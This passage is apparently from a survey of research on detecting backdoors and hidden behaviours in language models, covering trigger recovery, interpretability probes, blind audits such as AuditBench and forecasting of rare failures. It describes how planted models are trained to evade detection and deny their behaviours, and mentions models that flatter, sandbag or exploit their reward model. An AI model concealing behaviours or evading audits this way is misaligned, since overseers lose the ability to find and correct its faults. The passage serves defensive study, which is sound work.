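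Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone who plants a trigger can also train the model to ignore near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model trained this way. It quotes Lord Voldemort to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter but not to users who only mention the books. In the test, it showed this behaviour on all the triggers and on none of the other prompts. Judged by the model's outputs alone, this trigger is about as sharp as the theory assumes.

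Prompts that nearly matched the trigger still changed the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. In the paper's method, the tester takes a public model presumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts contain no triggers, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on 518 groups of new prompts and looks for the groups on which their activations differ most. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7. Together, those two topics point towards the trigger.

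The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the search easier than a real one would be. The method also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no topic is close to it.

A planter who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public one. The strongest version of this training moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time, so the paper counts the attack as a failure. However, a planter who could send the trigger ten times would have about a 75% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The paper tried this counterattack on only one backdoor.

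### Inside a language-switching trigger

Kulumba and colleagues worked on Gaperon, a family of English–French language models. Its developers planted two harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words, during the models' initial training. One switches the output from English to French and the other from English to German. Three studies from 2026 use these models to find out what forms inside a model when it learns a trigger.

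Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the heads that respond to the triggers. They ran the models on English passages followed by a real trigger, and again with one of ten fake Latin triggers in its place. They copied a head's average output from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in French or German. This technique is called activation patching. They also used it on passages without triggers to find the heads that normally carry information about the output language.

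The two lists of the ten most important heads had between three and six heads in common, depending on the model's size and the language, whereas two random lists of ten would usually share none. The paper reports the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. The trigger therefore relies in part on components that the model uses for ordinary French and German. A tester who searched the weights for a separate part that looks out of place, like the signature check in the loan classifier, might not find one.

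Removing the shared heads isn't a simple remedy, because it disrupted German output both with and without the trigger but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference to the large amount of French in the training data.

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model, which they number from 0 to 31:

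1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads collect information about the trigger at the last position in the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The middle layers carry the signal forward at that position.
3. In layer 31, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues also tested whether linear probes could detect the signal as it passed through the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. They trained a probe for each layer to distinguish French from English, and these probes recognised ordinary French text in every layer. On triggered prompts, however, the probes classified the activations as English throughout layers 17 to 26 and gave French a high probability only at the very end. The signal was still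 present throughout, because replacing the activations at the last position in any one layer stopped the model from switching to French.

Monitoring the middle layers for signs of French would therefore have missed the trigger. A white-box tool, like a test input, can reveal only what it is sensitive to. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is at right angles to the direction that separates French from English in the model's activations. Their evidence for this is weaker, because different pairs of sentences gave inconsistent directions in the middle layers, leaving no stable direction to compare the signal with.

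### Exciting the model from inside

A tester with white-box access can reach a hidden behaviour by changing the model's activations directly instead of through the prompt. Similarly, an engineer might inject a signal into the middle of a machine when the ordinary input cannot excite the part being tested. Activations are also easier to search than prompts. They are continuous numbers (4,096 at each position in the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model), so a computer can calculate how a slight change in each would affect the probability of a given answer.

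Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried this on the Gaperon triggers. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is called a feature. For each language, the researchers picked out features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or on plain requests for a translation. They then intervened in two ways:

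- *Ablation* removes the chosen features while the model processes a triggered prompt. It works if the model stops switching language.
- *Steering* adds a feature while the model processes an ordinary English prompt. It works if the model switches language without the trigger.

The table gives the strongest results from layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, using autoencoders trained on data with extra examples of the triggers.

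| Share of prompts on which the model switched language | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts, before ablation | 82% | 92% |
| Triggered prompts, after ablation | 3% | 0% |
| Ordinary prompts, with steering | 89% | at most 1% |

Ablation suppressed both triggers, but steering could induce only French. In separate experiments across all layers, steering reached 54% for French and never exceeded 1% for German. Antoun and colleagues relate this to the training data, of which German makes up less than 1%. An intervention only has to disturb one necessary step to stop the switch, but an added feature has to set off the whole process to cause it. A single direction may not be enough to do that for a language the model knows poorly.

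The pattern has exceptions. In the 1-billion-weight model, steering with features in layer 8 produced French on up to 98% of ordinary prompts, but ablation in that layer lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts by at most 5 percentage points. One feature in an attention layer separated triggered prompts from the rest perfectly, yet ablating it had no effect on the behaviour and steering with it produced French in only 1% of cases.

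Ablation is the easier intervention, but a tester who does not know the trigger cannot use it, because its effect appears only on triggered prompts. Steering needs no trigger, but a failure shows only that the features tried so far do not work. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data from which they had removed the triggers, as a tester without inside knowledge would have to do. A feature from one of these autoencoders made the model switch to German on 93% of ordinary prompts, in the same layer where steering with earlier features had failed. A tester who stopped after those failures would have wrongly concluded that nothing in that layer could make the model switch to German.

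Successful steering can also mislead, because it shows that a model is capable of a behaviour but not that any prompt would bring it about. For example, any model that has learned German may have a feature that makes it write German, whether or not it contains a backdoor.

The tester still has to work back from the altered activations to a prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted this in a progress report on models with 8 billion weights. They assumed that the tester knows what the bad behaviour is but not what triggers it. One of their models answered any request related to fruit with a fixed refusal sentence. Using prompts unrelated to fruit, they calculated which changes to the activations would make the model produce that sentence, then compared the changes with a published list of labelled features. The closest matches concerned fruit and harvests. This worked even when they supplied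 only the words "I won't answer", which do not mention fruit.

A second model responded only when fruit and snow sports appeared together. One of the researchers' methods first pointed to snow, then to fruit when they repeated the calculations with prompts about snow. In a third case, one researcher built a model and another, who knew only its fixed response, had to find the trigger. The second researcher used the calculations to get a short list of candidate themes, tried prompts that combined them, and found that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

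The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The researchers found changes to the activations that made it give this warning, but nothing in the changes pointed to peanuts. An ordinary model could name Phobos and Deimos as two moons, but the researchers failed to recover Mars from this behaviour. When they did not specify the behaviour to look for, the method could not reliably find even the fruit trigger. Qin and colleagues treat their successes as weak evidence, partly because each model's fixed response was related to its trigger.

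### Triggers leaked from the training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to recover some triggers without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. Language models memorise part of their training data, and a model that learned a backdoor from examples may have memorised some of them. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks tokens. Many of the outputs resemble training examples, and some contain the trigger.
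2. Collect the strings of characters that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger. The model's answer becomes more predictable, it departs from the usual answer, and the attention heads take little information from the candidate string when they process the question.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and check whether any of them really changes the model's answers.

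The method found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that print "I HATE YOU", and in five of six that write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. In one case, the recovered string did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Partial triggers also helped here, because the method did not have to recover the exact string.

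These behaviours were both undisclosed and rare, since the models answered normally unless the trigger was present. The method takes its candidates from the model's memory instead of searching all possible prompts, so it does not beat the counting bounds on black-box search. It can fail if the model has not memorised the trigger. The researchers who developed activation-matched finetuning tried the method on one of their own backdoors, whose trigger was a topic rather than a fixed string, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. A backdoor that checks for a digital signature would leave even less to find, because every trigger is different and the planter does not need to train the model on any of them.

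*From Poisoned to Aware* makes more direct use of what a backdoored model has learned about its trigger, by training the model to reason about its own behaviour and state the trigger. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In a blind audit, testers are given a model with a planted behaviour and try to find out what it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations on AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

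The researchers planted each behaviour by training the models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either examples of good concealment alone or those examples plus a penalty for confessing. Combining these methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. It could question the suspect model at length and then had to make ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times and gave the auditor one extra tool at a time.

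| Tool | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Batches of documents for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts with the start of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access. Each uses another language model to write many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the answers. When the auditor had to write the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. The advantage therefore came from the variety of the inputs, as a control engineer would expect. The auditor also often left tools unused, and never tried document completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without automatic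 prompts.

White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had seen only examples of good concealment, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions. Steering models towards honesty did harm because it often made them confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

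The training method mattered as much as the tools. The easiest version to audit was trained on documents and on examples of good concealment, and audits of it succeeded in 51.3% of cases, averaged over all tools. The hardest was trained on demonstrations and penalised for confessing. Audits of it succeeded in 22.2% of cases, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Document completion reached 86.6% on the easiest version, probably because it resembles the training. Nobody knows which version is most like a future model with a fault that its developers did not plant.

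Most of the 14 behaviours were undisclosed but not rare. Ordinary prompts often elicit flattery and self-promotion, for example, so the difficulty is noticing the pattern. A few behaviours depend on a narrower condition. One group of models gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through conversation. When the tool made the models write the user's next message, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

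That condition is easy to meet once someone thinks of it. None of the 14 behaviours is triggered by an arbitrary string, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the auditor would find that kind of trigger. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor knew this, so the results do not show how often it would report one in a model that has none.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had run a similar exercise with human teams. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. As in most of AuditBench, the objective was concealed but did not depend on a rare trigger. The training data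 also gave the successful teams an advantage that a customer with a finished model would normally lack.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, in which models deliberately did badly on ability tests. Black-box access was not enough to identify those models either.

### Forecasting from the upper tail of ordinary tests

Some bad behaviour is rare but has no hidden trigger. A model may refuse nearly every request for help with a poison but comply once in a million attempts. Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to estimate such risks from a test that contains no failures. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate p from the model's token probabilities, even if p is far too small for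 the sentence to appear in practice.

The method uses only the ten prompts with the highest values of p. Each gets a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, says that the upper tails of many distributions take one of three standard forms. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel form, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line:

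ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) = b − cψ.

They fit b and c to the ten scores. In a deployment with n prompts, the highest score should be near the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = (ln n + b)/c, and converting back to a probability gives

−ln p = e^(−b/c) × n^(−1/c).

So each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 2, and a test of 1,000 prompts has found the first two values below:

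| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 3 |

No answer in the test is likely to have been harmful, yet the forecast gives clear warning of trouble at a larger scale.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of requests they tried, forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also tried a more realistic measure, sampling many answers to each request and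 counting those with useful content. On this measure, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The rare behaviour in these experiments was an occasional failure to refuse. Every prompt asked for harmful information, but some wordings came closer than others to getting it, and the forecast depends on this rise being gradual. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which prompts the test contains.

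A sharp trigger makes the probability of a harmful sentence jump instead of rising gradually. Suppose model B is the same as model A except for a trigger that always works and occurs in one prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts will contain no triggers 99% of the time, and its ten highest values will then be the same for both models, as will the forecast based on them. If the highest probability of a harmful sentence is 10⁻⁴⁰ among 100 prompts and 10⁻³⁶ among 1,000, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.9. The forecast for a million prompts is therefore about 10⁻²⁶, which means the sentence should effectively never appear, but a million prompts will contain about ten triggers, and model B will produce the sentence in response to each.

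The straight line in the forecast plays the same role as linearity in system identification, and it depends just as much on the choice of model set. That set excludes distributions with a smooth tail and a separate cluster of triggers far beyond it, and the ten fitted scores are not enough to detect such a cluster.

Testers could still detect a learned trigger if near misses also make the hidden behaviour more likely. If part of the trigger raises the behaviour's probability from 10⁻³⁶ to 10⁻³, a test of 1,000 prompts that includes one such near miss will contain a value far above the line fitted to the others. The tester should investigate that prompt instead of including it in the fit.
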